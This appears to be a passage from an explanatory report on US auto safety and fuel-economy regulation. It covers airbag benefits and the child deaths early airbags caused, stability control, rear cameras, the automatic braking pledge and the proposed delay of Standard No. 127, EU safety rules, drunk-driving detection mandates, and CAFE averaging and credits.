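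Airbags saved many people, but far fewer than their supporters had expected. In 1977 NHTSA predicted that airbags would cut the risk of death by 40 percent and save 9,000 lives a year. Dummies had come through 35-mile-per-hour barrier crashes well, so the agency's analysts assumed that airbags would prevent nearly every death in frontal crashes up to that speed. In real crashes, people also die when they hit the side of the car, when they are thrown out of it, or when the passenger compartment collapses. Even the lowest estimate NHTSA used in 1984, a 20 percent reduction in the risk of death, was too high. The number of lives saved each year also fell short because most people now wear seat belts, so there are fewer deaths for airbags to prevent.

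Kahane estimated that all vehicle safety technologies together saved 613,501 lives from 1960 to 2012, including 27,621 in 2012, more than half of them by seat belts. NHTSA's newer *50 Years of Vehicle Safety Standards Saved Hundreds of Thousands of Lives* estimates that more than 860,000 deaths were prevented from 1968 to 2019, about 40,000 of them in 2019. In *Historical Analysis of Costs and Benefits of FMVSS*, Simons, Blincoe and Kahane (2024) estimated benefits of $17.3 trillion over those years and costs of about $1 trillion. Most of the benefit is the value they place on quality of life. The benefits were $3.7 trillion if only economic losses, such as wages and medical bills, are counted.

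Regulation accounts for only part of this, because carmakers would have installed some of the equipment anyway. Simons and colleagues attribute 63 percent of the net benefits to NHTSA's requirements and the rest to equipment that carmakers supplied voluntarily.

The split is especially hard to judge for airbags. In the first year of the passive-restraint rule, 91 percent of the cars that complied had automatic belts, and makers eventually sold 31 million such cars. The fear behind the 1981 rescission was justified for one kind of automatic belt. In 1987 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety looked at 253 parked cars with automatic lap and shoulder belts and found more than 99 percent of the belts unbuckled. Automatic belts that crossed only the chest mostly stayed connected, but they cut deaths by 32 percent, compared with 45 percent for an ordinary lap and shoulder belt. They may have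 been less effective because many people did not fasten the separate lap belt.

Every new car had two airbags by the 1997 model year, a year before the 1991 act required them, so the act deserves credit for few of the lives airbags saved in cars. The 1984 rule deserves more credit because it forced makers to offer some kind of passive restraint, and the alternative to airbags was automatic belts, which customers disliked. No one knows how many makers would have offered airbags without that rule.

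### Why early airbags killed people

In a severe frontal crash, an unbelted person stays in the seat for about 50 milliseconds and then flies forward, so the airbag has to fill within that time. Early designs burst out of the steering wheel or dashboard at 200 miles per hour or more, with the greatest force at the start. An adult sitting well back hit a full airbag, but the bag struck somebody a few inches away as it burst out.

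Standard 208 encouraged forceful airbags. In its test, a car carrying an unbelted dummy the size of an average man hit a rigid barrier at 30 miles per hour. Few Americans wore seat belts in the early 1980s, so testing without one was reasonable, but stopping an unbelted man meant filling the airbag with a lot of gas very quickly. The test did not include smaller dummies or dummies sitting closer to the airbag.

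The victims were mostly people whom the test left out. A baby in a rear-facing seat had its head next to the dashboard from the start of the trip. Unbelted children slid forward when the driver braked before a crash. Short drivers, mainly women, sat close to the wheel. NHTSA's *Special Crash Investigations*, a review of the episode, counts more than 290 people whom airbags killed in minor or moderate crashes between 1990 and the start of 2009. About two-thirds were passengers, and more than 90 percent of those passengers were infants or children. More than 80 percent of all the victims had no belt on or the wrong restraint. (These deaths are separate from those later caused by defective Takata inflators.)

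Investigators confirmed these cases one by one, and the crash statistics support their count. Kahane found that children up to 12 in the front seat had a 22 percent higher risk of death with an early airbag than with none. For babies in rear-facing seats, the risk in head-on crashes was about five and a half times as high with an airbag as without one. He calculated from these rates that early airbags caused a net 172 child deaths from 1993 to 2008, compared with the 171 that investigators had confirmed.

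NHTSA's totals for lives saved omit these children. Glassbrenner and Starnes count only people aged 13 and over as saved by airbags and treat the effect on younger children as neutral. Subtracting fewer than 200 deaths would hardly change a total of 50,457. But airbags mainly protected adults, many of whom could have protected themselves by wearing a seat belt, while most of the people airbags killed were too young to choose where they sat.

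### What officials knew

Regulators knew early on that airbags could endanger children. Kahane lists the danger among the reasons for the repeated delays to the original rule, and Dole's department discussed it in 1984. In 1991 NHTSA warned parents about using child seats in cars with airbags. The agency first confirmed a death from an airbag that year, and first confirmed a child's death in 1993.

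Some critics accuse officials of hiding the risk. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market advocacy group, makes this accusation in *Senate Should Pass on Joan Claybrook's Advice and Pass AV START Act*, an article written during a dispute with Claybrook over a bill on self-driving cars. According to the article, carmakers repeatedly warned Claybrook, who ran NHTSA from 1977 to 1981, that airbags could injure small children, and in 1979 she publicly mocked General Motors for delaying airbags over a hasty finding of that danger. The article also alleges that the agency withheld technical data and threatened to discipline a scientist who had publicized an unwelcome study. Congressional investigators later found "a systematic pattern of harassment" against him.

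Claybrook denied responsibility, as the article acknowledges. NHTSA's review treats the deaths as an unintended consequence of a device with well-documented benefits, and begins its account of them in 1991. The scientist's study used cadavers to compare airbags with belts in certain crashes, so his treatment is evidence that the agency resisted doubts about how well airbags worked, but not that it concealed a danger to children. The 1979 remark is more damaging, because it suggests that Claybrook, as head of the agency, knew of General Motors' finding and dismissed it. But the finding was public by then, and no carmaker was selling airbags while she was in office. Her successors had more than a decade to change the test before passenger airbags became common.

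### Labels, switches and weaker airbags

By late 1995 NHTSA had identified 30 deaths caused by airbags. The agency called this "a serious dilemma", because airbags were saving many more people than they killed. A redesign could help only buyers of new cars, and millions of families already owned cars with the old airbags.

For those families, the main remedy was to move children to the back seat. In January 1996 NHTSA and two other safety organizations brought together carmakers, insurers and police for a public campaign, and members pledged almost $10 million. That November the agency ordered new warning labels for the sun visor, the dashboard and rear-facing child seats. The share of surveyed parents who thought a child of eight or younger could safely ride in front of an airbag fell from 78 percent in 1996 to 18 percent by 2002.

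Children also became less likely to ride in front, though mainly the youngest. NHTSA examined crash records for 363,579 children in three states. Between 1995 and 2001, the share riding in front fell from 26 to 8 percent among those up to age three, but only from 39 to 35 percent among those aged eight to twelve. Airbag deaths also fell by about two-thirds in the youngest group and only a little in the oldest.

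From 1995 NHTSA let makers install a switch in vehicles with no back seat, such as many pickup trucks, so that the driver could turn off the passenger's airbag. From late 1997 owners of other vehicles could apply to have a switch added. Few did, and by August 2002 the agency knew of only 12,513 vehicles with an added switch.

Drivers often set the factory switches wrongly. In a survey of 3,182 pickups in 2000, they had turned the airbag off for 86 percent of babies but for only 30 percent of children aged 11 or 12. They had also turned it off for 15 percent of adults under 60, who needed it. Kahane estimates that by the end of 2012 the switches had prevented 22 child deaths, while 114 adults had died because someone had left the airbag off. The switches may still have been worthwhile, because without them makers might not have been able to put passenger airbags in pickups until the mid-2000s,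 and those airbags saved 453 adults.

The most effective change to the cars came in March 1997, when NHTSA relaxed its crash test. Instead of crashing a car into a barrier, makers could mount it on a sled that slowed more gradually. Airbags could pass this test with less force, so most makers removed some of the propellant, a change known as "depowering". Nearly all new vehicles had the weaker airbags by the 1999 model year.

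From 1998 to 2003, investigators confirmed 353 child deaths per billion vehicle-years (one vehicle registered for one year) with the early airbags and 62 with the redesigned ones, a fall of 83 percent. Both figures cover the same years, so children's move to the back seat cannot explain much of the difference. The redesigned airbags seem to have protected adults as well as the early ones did. With the early airbags, 1,293 drivers died in frontal crashes for every 1,000 who died in other crashes, compared with 1,291 with the redesigned ones.

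In May 2000 NHTSA issued a rule requiring advanced airbags, which adjust to the person in the seat. Makers had to phase them in between September 2003 and September 2006. Most chose a weight sensor that switches the passenger's airbag off when a small child is in the seat, although the rule also allows an airbag that inflates gently. The rule restored the barrier test with an unbelted dummy the size of a man but lowered the speed to between 20 and 25 miles per hour. It also added a 30-mile-per-hour test with a belted dummy the size of a small woman. A later phase-in, which ended in 2012, raised the speed of that test to 35 miles per hour.

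The table compares the three generations by a broader measure, all deaths of children in the front passenger seat in frontal crashes, whatever killed them.

| Airbag | Test with an unbelted adult dummy | Child deaths per billion vehicle-years |
|---|---|---|
| Early, to about 1997 | Barrier, up to 30 mph | 992 |
| Redesigned, from 1998 | Sled, about 30 mph | 218 |
| Advanced, phased in 2003–2006 | Barrier, 20–25 mph | 207 |

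The first figure comes from 1998 to 2004 and the other two from 2004 to 2011, when fewer children rode in front, so the table exaggerates the effect of the redesign. The difference between redesigned and advanced airbags is not statistically significant, but advanced airbags have the clear advantage of not relying on the driver to remember a switch.

### Do drivers take back the gain?

In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that safety regulation had not reduced road deaths. He reasoned that careless driving is less dangerous for drivers in better-protected cars, so they will drive less carefully. He concluded that the new equipment had saved some car occupants, but that more pedestrians had died and more nonfatal accidents had occurred.

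NHTSA's formula cannot show whether more reckless driving cancels out the benefit of airbags. Suppose that 10,000 people would die without airbags. With airbags, drivers become more reckless, and 11,628 people have crashes that would kill them without an airbag. If airbags prevent 14 percent of those deaths, 10,000 people still die, as many as before. But the formula reports 1,628 lives saved, more than the 1,400 it would report if driving had not changed.

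Kahane's long-run figures allow a rough check on whether drivers offset safety technology by taking more risks. He separates the fall in deaths per mile into the part due to vehicle technology and the part due to everything else, including how people drive. Between 1983 and 2012, the technology cut the risk of death per mile by about half. If drivers had offset the whole gain, the risk from everything else would have had to double, but it fell by about 16 percent. That counts strongly against a complete offset but not against a partial one. Drunk driving declined and emergency care improved over those years, so one might have expected a bigger fall. Kahane attributes the shortfall to changes in the population and in where people drove.

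Studies disagree on whether safety equipment makes people drive less carefully. In 1995 Steven Peterson, George Hoffer and Edward Millner reported that people in cars with airbags drove more aggressively, enough to cancel the driver's protection and endanger others. But buyers could choose whether to have an airbag at that time, and those who chose one may already have differed from other drivers. Seat-belt laws provide a cleaner test because they changed the behavior of people who kept the same cars. In 2003 Alma Cohen and Liran Einav found that higher belt use under these laws reduced total deaths, though by less than NHTSA had estimated, and they found no significant evidence that drivers became more careless. Airbags seem even less likely to make drivers careless, since a driver has no reason to notice one on an ordinary trip.

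### Test conditions and monitoring

Carmakers designed airbags to pass the test, so the choice of dummy partly determined whom the airbags protected. By the mid-1990s most people wore belts, but the test still used an unbelted male dummy. The results after 1997 suggest that the extra force had given adults very little extra protection. NHTSA could not have been sure of that in 1984, and if belt use had stayed low, more adults might have died with weaker airbags. But the danger to children was already under discussion, so NHTSA could have tested much earlier for harm to a child or a small woman.

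Dole intended the gradual phase-in partly to let the department compare devices in use, but the phase-in put few passenger airbags on the road. Makers then raised the share of new cars with airbags on both sides from 5 percent in the 1992 model year to 90 percent in 1995. By the time enough children had died for investigators to see a pattern, most new cars had the dangerous design.

Case-by-case investigation still found the problem sooner than statistics could have. A few dozen deaths are hard to detect among the tens of thousands on American roads each year, but an investigator can see that a child died in a crash that everyone should have survived. The method depends on police and others reporting such crashes. NHTSA confirmed only one death in 2008 and stopped publishing regular counts after that year, though it kept investigating. Kahane warns that reporting may have become less complete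 as the public forgot about the danger.

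## How have later safety technologies reached new cars?

When NHTSA wrote its passive-restraint rules, few cars had airbags, so the agency had to predict their effect from crash tests with dummies. With most later technologies, makers sold the equipment first, researchers compared crashes in cars with and without it, and NHTSA issued a rule once many new cars had it.

Safety ratings helped these technologies spread before any rule required them. NHTSA's New Car Assessment Program (NCAP) awards stars to new models and recommends certain technologies. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund, runs its own tests and gives awards that carmakers advertise. Neither program can keep a car off the market.

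### Stability control

Electronic stability control detects a skid by comparing where the driver is steering with where the car is going. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Issues with Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards* (2017), it became standard equipment on one make in 1998. Some other makes then adopted it.

Because stability control spread unevenly, researchers could measure its effect. NHTSA compared models that had it as standard with earlier versions of the same models, using as a baseline crashes that stability control could do little to prevent. The agency found that stability control reduced single-vehicle crashes by 34 percent for cars and 59 percent for sport utility vehicles, which roll over more easily once they slide.

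In April 2007, when about 29 percent of new vehicles had stability control, NHTSA issued Standard No. 126 to require it. The requirement covered 55 percent of each maker's vehicles from September 2008, then 75 percent, then 95 percent, and all of them from September 2011. NHTSA had first proposed starting at 30 percent, but makers were already installing it faster than that.

Carmakers planned to put stability control in 71 percent of their vehicles by the 2011 model year even without a rule, so NHTSA counted only the benefits of installing it in the rest. It estimated that stability control would save 5,300 to 9,600 lives a year if every vehicle on the road had it, and that the rule would account for 1,547 to 2,534 of those. In 2011 the agency checked the crash records again and found 23 percent fewer fatal crashes among cars with stability control and 20 percent fewer among light trucks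 with it.

### Rear cameras

The statistical case for rear cameras was weaker, and the push for them came from parents. In 2002 a New York pediatrician backed his car over his two-year-old son, Cameron Gulbransen, whom he couldn't see. A 2008 act named after the boy required NHTSA to issue a rule by February 2011 enlarging the area behind the car that drivers must be able to see.

The act let NHTSA choose the device. The rule the agency eventually issued, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Rear Visibility*, presents evidence that cameras helped drivers more than parking sensors or extra mirrors did.

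Cost was the main difficulty. According to NHTSA figures in HealthDay's *Backup Cameras Save Kids' Lives, Study Says*, reversing vehicles kill about 210 people a year and injure 15,000. Cameras would prevent only some of those deaths, and NHTSA estimated that they would cost more than $15 million per life saved. The department valued a life at about $9 million at the time. The Secretary of Transportation postponed the rule several times, as the act allowed. In one letter to Congress, he said the rule would probably not be ready until January 2015, according to *NHTSA Punts Again On Requiring Rearview Cameras* by the law firm Crowell & Moring. Parents and safety groups sued in 2013, and NHTSA issued the rule in spring 2014.

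The rule requires that a reversing driver be able to see an area 10 feet wide and 20 feet long directly behind the car. It applied to 10 percent of each maker's vehicles from May 2016, 40 percent from May 2017 and all of them from May 2018. NHTSA expected that 73 percent of new vehicles would have had cameras by then even without the rule.

Early results of the backup camera mandate look good but rest on small numbers. The American Academy of Pediatrics publicized a study of children under five hit by reversing vehicles between 2011 and 2024, covering 71 patients at one trauma center and 28 cases from public records in nearby counties. After the mandate, cases per year fell to about a third of their earlier level, and publicly reported deaths fell by 78 percent. The mandate alone probably can't explain such a large drop, because many older cars without cameras were still on the road after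 2018. In 2017, Jessica Cicchino of IIHS estimated from police reports that cameras reduced backing crashes of all kinds by 17 percent.

### A voluntary pledge on automatic braking

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) uses cameras, radar or both to detect an imminent collision ahead. It warns the driver, then brakes if the driver does nothing, or adds braking force if the driver brakes too lightly.

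Makers first developed automatic emergency braking (AEB) to prevent rear-end crashes, which are very common but seldom fatal. In 2019 light vehicles were involved in nearly 2.2 million of them, and 1,798 people died, according to NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), the rule that now requires AEB. Motor vehicles killed 6,272 pedestrians that year. To save many lives, AEB therefore has to recognize pedestrians as well as cars.

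In March 2016 NHTSA and IIHS announced that 20 automakers, which together held more than 99 percent of the American market, had promised to put automatic emergency braking (AEB) in at least 95 percent of their new vehicles. Officials expected this to make AEB standard about three years sooner than a rule could. By 2022 about 90 percent of new light vehicles had it. Automakers had until 2026 to include heavy pickups and vans of up to 10,000 pounds. They met that goal, according to IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (December 2, 2026). Stellantis was the last to do so.

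The pledge was easy to meet partly because its performance requirements were low. IIHS tested cars at 12 and 25 miles per hour, and a system qualified if it reduced the car's speed by 10 miles per hour in one test or by 5 in both. A car could hit the target at 15 miles per hour in the faster test and still pass. The pledge did not cover pedestrians.

### What automatic braking has achieved

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) has prevented a large share of rear-end crashes. MITRE, a nonprofit research organization, runs a partnership in which carmakers share data on the equipment in each car. MITRE's *Partnering to Advance Traffic Safety* (2025) describes a study that linked these data to police reports on 21.2 million crashes in 16 states. Cars with AEB had 49 percent fewer crashes in which they ran into the vehicle ahead. The reduction grew from 46 percent for model years 2015–2017 to 52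 percent for 2021–2023.

A follow-up, MITRE's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025), examined only crashes that injured someone. MITRE found that AEB prevented up to 60 percent of rear-end crashes with injuries, with the best results in the newest cars. Many of the manufacturers whose products MITRE studied also supplied data, but IIHS independently estimated that AEB cut rear-end crashes by 50 percent.

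The results for pedestrians are much weaker. In MITRE's study, AEB with pedestrian detection reduced frontal crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and other people outside vehicles by 9 percent. IIHS found a 25 to 27 percent reduction in pedestrian crashes, but no benefit on unlit roads at night. This matters because 77 percent of pedestrian deaths happen in the dark.

### What Standard No. 127 demands

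In 2021, before the makers had completed the pledge, Congress ordered NHTSA to require AEB in all new passenger vehicles. NHTSA issued Standard No. 127 in May 2024, arguing that the pledge covered only low speeds, while the vast majority of deaths and injuries happen above 25 miles per hour.

| | Voluntary pledge | Standard No. 127 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of each maker's vehicles | At least 95% | All |
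| Top test speed behind another vehicle | 25 mph | 62 mph |
| Result required in that test | Some loss of speed | No contact |
| Pedestrians | Not covered | No contact, in daylight and darkness |
| Speeds at which AEB must work | Not specified | Up to 90 mph for vehicles, 45 mph for pedestrians |

The system must warn the driver and apply the brakes at speeds up to 90 miles per hour when a crash with the vehicle ahead is imminent, but it must prevent the crash only at lower speeds. In NHTSA's tests, the car must stop in time from up to 50 miles per hour without the driver braking, and from up to 62 if the driver also brakes.

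The pedestrian tests use a mannequin that crosses the road or moves out from behind parked cars, for example. At night, the car has to detect the mannequin by headlight.

Automatic braking is much harder at higher speeds because braking distance rises with the square of speed. Under hard braking on a dry road, a car needs about 26 feet to stop from 25 miles per hour and about 160 feet to stop from 62. To avoid contact at 62, a system has to start braking much earlier, when a crash is less certain and the driver may still be planning to steer around the obstacle. Braking too early can cause a rear-end collision.

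NHTSA therefore added two tests in which the car must not brake sharply without cause, one where it drives over a steel plate in the road and one where it passes between two parked cars. Carmakers must also provide a warning light for malfunctions and may not install a switch whose only purpose is to turn AEB off, except on police vehicles.

NHTSA expected most cars to need only better software and about 5 percent to need an extra radar. It estimated that the standard would cost $354 million a year, or about $22 a vehicle if makers sell 16 million. It also expected the standard to save at least 362 lives and prevent or reduce 24,321 injuries a year.

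Carmakers disputed this. Harris, Cheatum and Brown (2026) recount in *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* that the industry's main association, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, and several makers asked NHTSA to reconsider the standard. The agency made only small changes in November 2024. The association's president called this "a disastrous decision" that would frustrate drivers, raise prices and do little for safety. The association sued in January 2025, days before a new administration took office. The court put the case on hold at the government's request while the department reviewed the standard.

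### The proposal to wait until 2031

On November 24, 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the automatic emergency braking deadline from September 2029 to September 2031, or September 2032 for small manufacturers. The 2029 deadline stands unless NHTSA issues a final rule changing it, although the title of its announcement, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, makes the change sound final. The public has 60 days to comment after the proposal appears in the Federal Register.

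NHTSA's reason is that the technology "has not progressed as much as expected". In its preliminary tests, 2025 model-year cars had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. The agency also asked for evidence on unnecessary braking and the danger it creates.

In 2024 NHTSA had been more optimistic, reporting that many cars from 2019 and 2020 could repeatedly avoid the target, even at speeds above those in its existing tests. Both findings can be true, because a car that passes some harder tests may still fail others, and Standard No. 127 requires it to pass them all. But NHTSA seems to have underestimated how hard it would be to get cars to pass the remaining tests.

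Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) calls the proposal an "unnecessary delay". The group, an alliance of consumer, medical and insurance organizations, says that carmakers already had more than five years to comply and that 90 percent of new cars have some form of AEB. It finds the delay "particularly confounding" because the same department is fast-tracking automated vehicles, which also rely on automatic braking. In June 2026, for example, NHTSA (2026) proposed changing its brake standard to suit vehicles without manual controls.

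The 90 percent figure is weak evidence that makers could meet the 2029 deadline, because it includes systems that only slow a car a little at 25 miles per hour. The comparison with automated vehicles is also limited, because a robotaxi company can put expensive sensors on a few thousand cars and choose where they drive, while Standard No. 127 applies to even the cheapest new cars on any road. Still, the group is right that the department would be inconsistent if it accepted that automatic braking is reliable enough to replace a driver but not to assist one.

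Delaying the standard would also lead to more deaths. NHTSA estimated in 2024 that each year's new vehicles would save at least 362 lives over their time on the road if they met the standard. If two years' worth of vehicles did not meet it, about 720 more people would die, though the number would be lower if makers improved their systems early.

NHTSA could reduce that loss by postponing only the hardest tests. Its 2023 proposal gave carmakers three years to meet most requirements and four to meet some of the pedestrian tests in darkness. The agency dropped the separate dates in 2024 because it thought five years would be enough for everything. The new proposal would delay the easier requirements along with the difficult ones.

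### The European package

The European Union chose easier requirements and earlier dates. The General Safety Regulation, Regulation (EU) 2019/2144, requires technologies including AEB, lane-keeping, drowsiness warnings and intelligent speed assistance. Most became compulsory for all new cars in July 2024, and AEB that detects pedestrians and cyclists became compulsory for all new cars in July 2026.

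Europe requires automatic emergency braking (AEB) to work only at speeds up to 60 kilometers (37 miles) per hour, so carmakers could comply with simpler systems. All new cars in Europe will give pedestrians some protection at least three years before all new cars in the United States do, but the European systems will help pedestrians less on fast roads than the American ones.

Intelligent speed assistance is the most contentious part of the package. The car works out the speed limit from a camera that reads road signs, a digital map or both. Carmakers can choose among four ways for the car to respond when the driver exceeds the limit: a flashing signal followed by a sound, a vibration, an accelerator pedal that pushes back, or an automatic reduction in speed. The driver can always override the system by pressing harder on the pedal. The driver can also switch it off, but it comes back on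 the next time the car starts.

Supporters' trial evidence came mostly from versions that actively limited the car's speed. The European Transport Safety Council, a road-safety group in Brussels, had campaigned for the technology but objected to the sound-only option because drivers would find it annoying and turn it off. They are more likely to do so if the system misreads signs. American drivers reacted in much the same way to the 1974 seat-belt interlock, although the off switch in Europe may prevent a similar backlash.

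The European Commission predicted that the whole package would save more than 25,000 lives by 2038. Researchers will struggle to isolate the effect of speed assistance, because cars gained it at the same time as automatic emergency braking and lane-keeping, and crash records rarely show whether the driver had switched it off.

### Ordering technology that isn't ready

The 2021 American law that required automatic emergency braking also gave the Transportation Department three years to require a system that no carmaker sold. It would detect a drunk or otherwise impaired driver and prevent or limit driving. The system must work passively, so drivers would not have to blow into a tube, as people with drunk-driving convictions often must.

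Drunk driving is a far larger problem than the one rear cameras address. In 2023, 12,429 people died in crashes involving a driver over the legal alcohol limit, about 30 percent of all road deaths, according to NHTSA's report to Congress, *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2026). But NHTSA did not issue a rule by the November 2024 deadline. The law allows up to three more years if a standard cannot yet meet the criteria of the 1966 Act. *KILL-SWITCH UPDATE* (Fix, 2026), a column critical of the mandate, noted on October 24 that NHTSA had not proposed a rule. The agency's February report gives no date for one.

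Accuracy is the biggest obstacle for systems that detect drunk drivers. Americans make about 227 billion driving trips a year. NHTSA warned that a system with 99.9 percent accuracy could still make millions to tens of millions of mistakes, but even that seems too low, because an error on one trip in a thousand would mean about 227 million mistakes a year. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention estimated 127 million episodes of drunk driving in 2020, so roughly two-thirds of the drivers the system stopped would be sober. NHTSA knows of no technology that comes close to 99.9 percent accuracy.

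A standard also needs an objective test that doesn't require a drunk person in every test car. NHTSA has built a prototype device that imitates a drunk driver's breath, but no production car has a suitable sensor to try it on. The agency also hasn't decided what a car should do if it detects impairment during a trip, since stopping in a traffic lane could cause a crash.

The Reason Foundation's *Examining ignition kill switch mandates for technology that isn't ready* argues that simpler measures against drunk driving would be more cost-effective. A mandate can still be useful before a technology is ready, because suppliers can expect a large market if they succeed. But NHTSA and a group backed by carmakers have been developing alcohol sensors since 2008, and the passive versions are still not ready for sale. For now, safety ratings may do more to get such technology into new cars. IIHS plans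 to count features that address impaired driving and other risky behavior toward its top award by 2030.

### What a mandate adds to ratings and the market

Mandates bring safety technology to vehicles that ratings alone don't reach. NHTSA observed that only about 70 percent of vehicles had stability control or rear cameras while its ratings program recommended them. Makers tend to add new equipment to expensive models first, so buyers of cheap cars probably gained the most from the rules.

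Mandates can also raise the quality of equipment that most cars already have. About 90 percent of new vehicles in 2022 had some kind of automatic emergency braking (AEB), but only about 65 percent met the test in NHTSA's ratings program, and neither figure measures how well the systems detected pedestrians at night. Once a standard applies, a maker whose system fails the test has to recall the cars, whereas a maker that fell short of the pledge risked only bad publicity.

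Ratings can change much faster than rules. IIHS introduced a pedestrian test in 2019, later added night tests, and in 2024 replaced its original AEB test with a higher-speed one that also uses a motorcycle and a semitrailer as targets. Makers responded to these tests years before Standard No. 127 was due to take effect. NHTSA has also proposed adding automatic braking in reverse to its ratings without first making it compulsory, a change that Consumer Reports supports. By contrast, Legis1's *NHTSA Facing Implementation Backlog On Mandated Safety Rules* (2026) reports that NHTSA had completed 38 of the 57 rules that Congress ordered in three transportation acts between 2012 and 2021.

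The case for a mandate is strongest when the equipment protects someone other than the buyer. Congress's audit office, GAO (2026), reports that drivers killed about 9,200 pedestrians and cyclists in 2024, about 65 percent more than in 2010. Car buyers have less reason to pay for these people's safety than for their own, and NHTSA doubted that ratings would spread pedestrian detection as quickly as they had other equipment. IIHS's tests have partly eased that doubt, since most current systems can detect pedestrians. But only a standard can prevent a maker from selling a car that detects them poorly in the dark.

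## How does a fuel-economy standard differ from an equipment rule?

Standard No. 127 will apply to every new car, so a maker won't be able to offset a model that brakes badly with one that brakes well. Fuel-economy rules allow that kind of offset. The US standard, Corporate Average Fuel Economy (CAFE), sets an average for the vehicles a maker sells in a model year, so an individual car can fall far below that average and still be legal.

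Congress created CAFE in 1975 to cut the country's oil consumption, after an Arab oil embargo had caused shortages and sharp price rises. For that purpose, a gallon saved in a small car is worth as much as a gallon saved in a pickup. The first standard required a maker's passenger cars to average 18 miles per gallon (mpg) in model year 1978, and the requirement rose to 27.5 by 1985. According to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), the average new car or light truck went from about 13 mpg on the road in 1975 to 22 in 1987. Gasoline prices also rose steeply for part of that time, so the standards account for only part of the improvement.

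### How the average works

NHTSA sets the standards, and EPA calculates each maker's average from laboratory tests. It uses a harmonic mean:

average mpg = total vehicles / sum of (vehicles of each model / mpg of that model)

Suppose a carmaker sells equal numbers of two models, one that gets 25 mpg and one that gets 50. The ordinary average is 37.5 mpg, but the harmonic mean is 2 / (1/25 + 1/50) = 33.3 mpg. If each car drives 100 miles, the first burns four gallons and the second burns two, so together they cover 200 miles on six gallons, or 33.3 mpg.

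The fuel-economy formula rewards makers for improving their least efficient models. Raising a truck from 15 to 20 mpg saves 1.67 gallons every 100 miles, while raising a small car from 50 to 55 mpg saves only 0.18.

Makers no longer all have to meet the same fuel-economy standard. Since model year 2011, the target for each car or light truck has depended on its footprint, the distance between its axles multiplied by the distance between its left and right wheels. Smaller vehicles have higher targets. A maker's standard is the harmonic mean of the targets for all the vehicles it sells.

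Suppose a maker sells 100,000 small cars with a target of 50 mpg and 100,000 large ones with a target of 40. Its standard is 44.4 mpg. If the small cars get 45 mpg and the large ones get 42, the maker's average is 43.4, so it falls short by 1 mpg. Selling more small cars would make the shortfall worse, because only the small cars miss their target.

A maker's standard therefore depends on what its customers buy, and nobody knows it exactly until the model year ends. NHTSA's figures for the whole industry are projections, as the agency notes in *The Safer Affordable Fuel-Efficient (SAFE) Vehicles Rule III* (2025), the proposal that led to the current rule.

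### Credits and fines

A maker earns one credit per vehicle for every tenth of a mile per gallon by which it beats its standard. It can save credits for up to five years, use them to cover a shortfall from the previous three, or move some of them between its car and truck fleets. A 2007 law also let NHTSA set up a market in which makers could sell credits to each other. The maker in the example is 10 credits short on each of 200,000 cars, so it would need about 2 million.

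Electric cars made selling credits very profitable. The Department of Energy converts an electric car's energy use into miles per gallon, and for years its formula multiplied the result by more than six to encourage production. A company that sold only electric cars therefore had far more credits than it needed. NHTSA calls this "a windfall" and argues that the buyers of credits could have spent the money on improving their own cars. Trading can let the industry save the same amount of fuel for less money, because the makers that can save it most cheaply do more of it, but only if each credit represents fuel actually saved. The multiplier gave electric cars credit for much more fuel than they saved.

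A maker without enough credits had to pay a fine for each vehicle. The rate began at $5 for each tenth of a mile per gallon below the standard and had reached $17 for model year 2024. At $17, the maker in the example would owe 10 × $17 × 200,000 = $34 million, or $170 a car. Some European luxury brands paid fines for years and passed the cost on to their customers. General Motors paid about $128 million for model years 2016 and 2017, and Stellantis, which owns Chrysler and Jeep, paid about $236 million for 2018 and 2019.

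Missing a CAFE standard costs a maker money, but it doesn't lead to a recall, as a breach of a safety standard does.

### What makers did with their freedom

CAFE lets automakers choose how to meet the standard. They can improve engines or transmissions, cut weight, reduce air resistance, build hybrids, or change prices so that people buy more of the efficient models. NHTSA has to judge how much the industry can improve fuel economy, but it doesn't have to choose a device, as it did with airbags. It can also raise the standard a little every year. An equipment rule brings little further improvement to new cars once they all have the equipment, unless the regulator makes the test harder.

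The main weakness of fuel-economy standards has been the boundary between cars and light trucks, because light trucks have separate, easier standards. The distinction made sense in 1975, when most light trucks carried cargo. But manufacturers learned to build family vehicles that counted as trucks. According to NHTSA, they almost stopped making station wagons, which counted as cars, and sold minivans and crossovers instead. The agency says 68 percent of new light vehicles now meet the legal definition of a truck, although most of these aren't very useful for carrying cargo and can't realistically drive off road. Manufacturers give some vehicles all-wheel drive or a third row of seats mainly so that they qualify as trucks.

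This shift cancelled out some of the early gains. According to the EPA, the average for all new light vehicles fell from 22 mpg in 1987 to about 19 in 2004, even though neither the car standard nor the truck standard was lower in 2004 than in 1987.

NHTSA is redrawing the boundary between cars and trucks, starting in model year 2030, according to ABC News' *Trump administration rolls back fuel economy standards for automakers* (2026). Moving crossovers into the car class can lower the average for both classes. Suppose a maker sells equal numbers of cars at 40 mpg, crossovers at 30 and pickups at 20. Reclassifying the crossovers from trucks to cars lowers its car average from 40 to 34.3 and its truck average from 24 to 20, although it sells the same vehicles and its overall average is still 27.7. Anyone comparing standards from before and after 2030 will have to allow for this.

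Footprint targets also give makers a reason to build bigger vehicles, since a longer wheelbase gets a lower fuel-economy target. Kate Whitefoot and Steven Skerlos simulated makers' choices in a 2012 paper, *Design incentives to increase vehicle size created from the U.S. footprint-based fuel economy standards*. They estimated that the average vehicle could grow by 2 to 32 percent, depending on how much buyers value size. Vehicles might have grown anyway, because Americans like large ones. Under the old uniform standard, the cheapest way to comply was often to make cars smaller and lighter, which many people thought was dangerous.

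### Did lighter cars cost lives?

When two cars collide, the lighter one changes speed more abruptly. If a 3,000-pound car and a 4,000-pound car meet head-on at 30 mph each and stick together, the lighter car's speed changes by about 34 mph and the heavier car's by about 26. Smaller cars also have less room to crumple. In the 1980s, critics of CAFE argued that it was causing deaths by pushing people into smaller, lighter cars.

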